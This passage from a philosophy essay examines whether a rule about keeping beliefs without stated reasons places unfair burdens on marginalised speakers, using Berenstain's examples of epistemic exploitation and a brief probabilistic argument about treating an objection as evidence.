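But Wood, unlike Ruth, could have told anyone what the man did and how she felt when he came near her desk. She lacked only a name for it, whereas Ruth has 17 points but nothing she can describe. A sensible version of the rule would therefore accept a plain account of events as a reason, even if no recognised term covers it. It would also require Ruth to give her reasons only to herself. If the host insists on hearing them, she can refuse without breaking the rule, and she needn't conclude from her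 silence that he is right.

### The burden on the speaker

Following the rule can also burden the people Ruth listens to. Berenstain uses the term "epistemic exploitation" for cases where privileged people compel marginalised people to explain the oppression they face. The work is unpaid and tiring, and it takes time from other things. In one of her examples, a white stranger touches the hair of Amina, a Black woman, who tells her not to. Amina's white companion, Ben, asks why she was so rude. Amina can either give him a history lesson she doesn't want to give, or decline and risk looking like the stereotype of the angry Black woman.

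A defender of the rule can reply that declining to change one's mind is different from demanding an explanation. Ben could have said nothing, stayed unsure and read about it later. Neal (2018), in *Epistemic Entrapment*, discusses Berenstain's argument in terms of a right of exit. By that standard too, the problem begins when Amina can't end the conversation without facing consequences. Ben could at least let her change the subject.

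This reply addresses Ben's question but not the opinion behind it, that Amina was rude. If he declines to update, he will go on thinking so, and his silence will hurt her almost as much as the question did. The rule makes this easy for him because it lets him keep a belief without a reason. Ben ought to ask what his first impression is based on, which is very little if he has never had to think about strangers touching his hair.

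Ben could also treat Amina's objection as evidence, without asking her anything. Suppose he starts with a 10% chance that the stranger did something seriously wrong. If people object that sharply to half of serious wrongs and to only one in twenty harmless gestures, her objection should multiply the odds by ten, which raises the chance to about 53%.

Berenstain's other main example shows someone ignoring reasons, although at first it looks only like a case against demanding them. Summer, a graduate student, says sexism influenced her department's decision to give every fellowship to a man, and another student, Dean, tells her to explain how. She says that known harassers sit on the committee, that the head of department protects them, that the committee seldom gives merit awards to women, and that some of its members have harassed her. Dean answers that she misread those incidents and is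 bitter about losing. Berenstain thinks Dean would be more likely to believe the same account from Ryan, a male student.

Dean has had his reasons and isn't following the rule. He would have noticed this at the fourth step if he had applied it carefully. Imagining Ryan giving the same account removes Dean's prejudice against Summer, but also the fact that she was in the room when the harassment happened. He should instead imagine someone he respects who saw what she saw.

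Summer's experience is better evidence for some of her claims than for others. She knows directly from it that members of the committee harassed her, but she is partly inferring that sexism decided this year's fellowships. The record of past awards would help to settle that question, and Dean can look it up himself.
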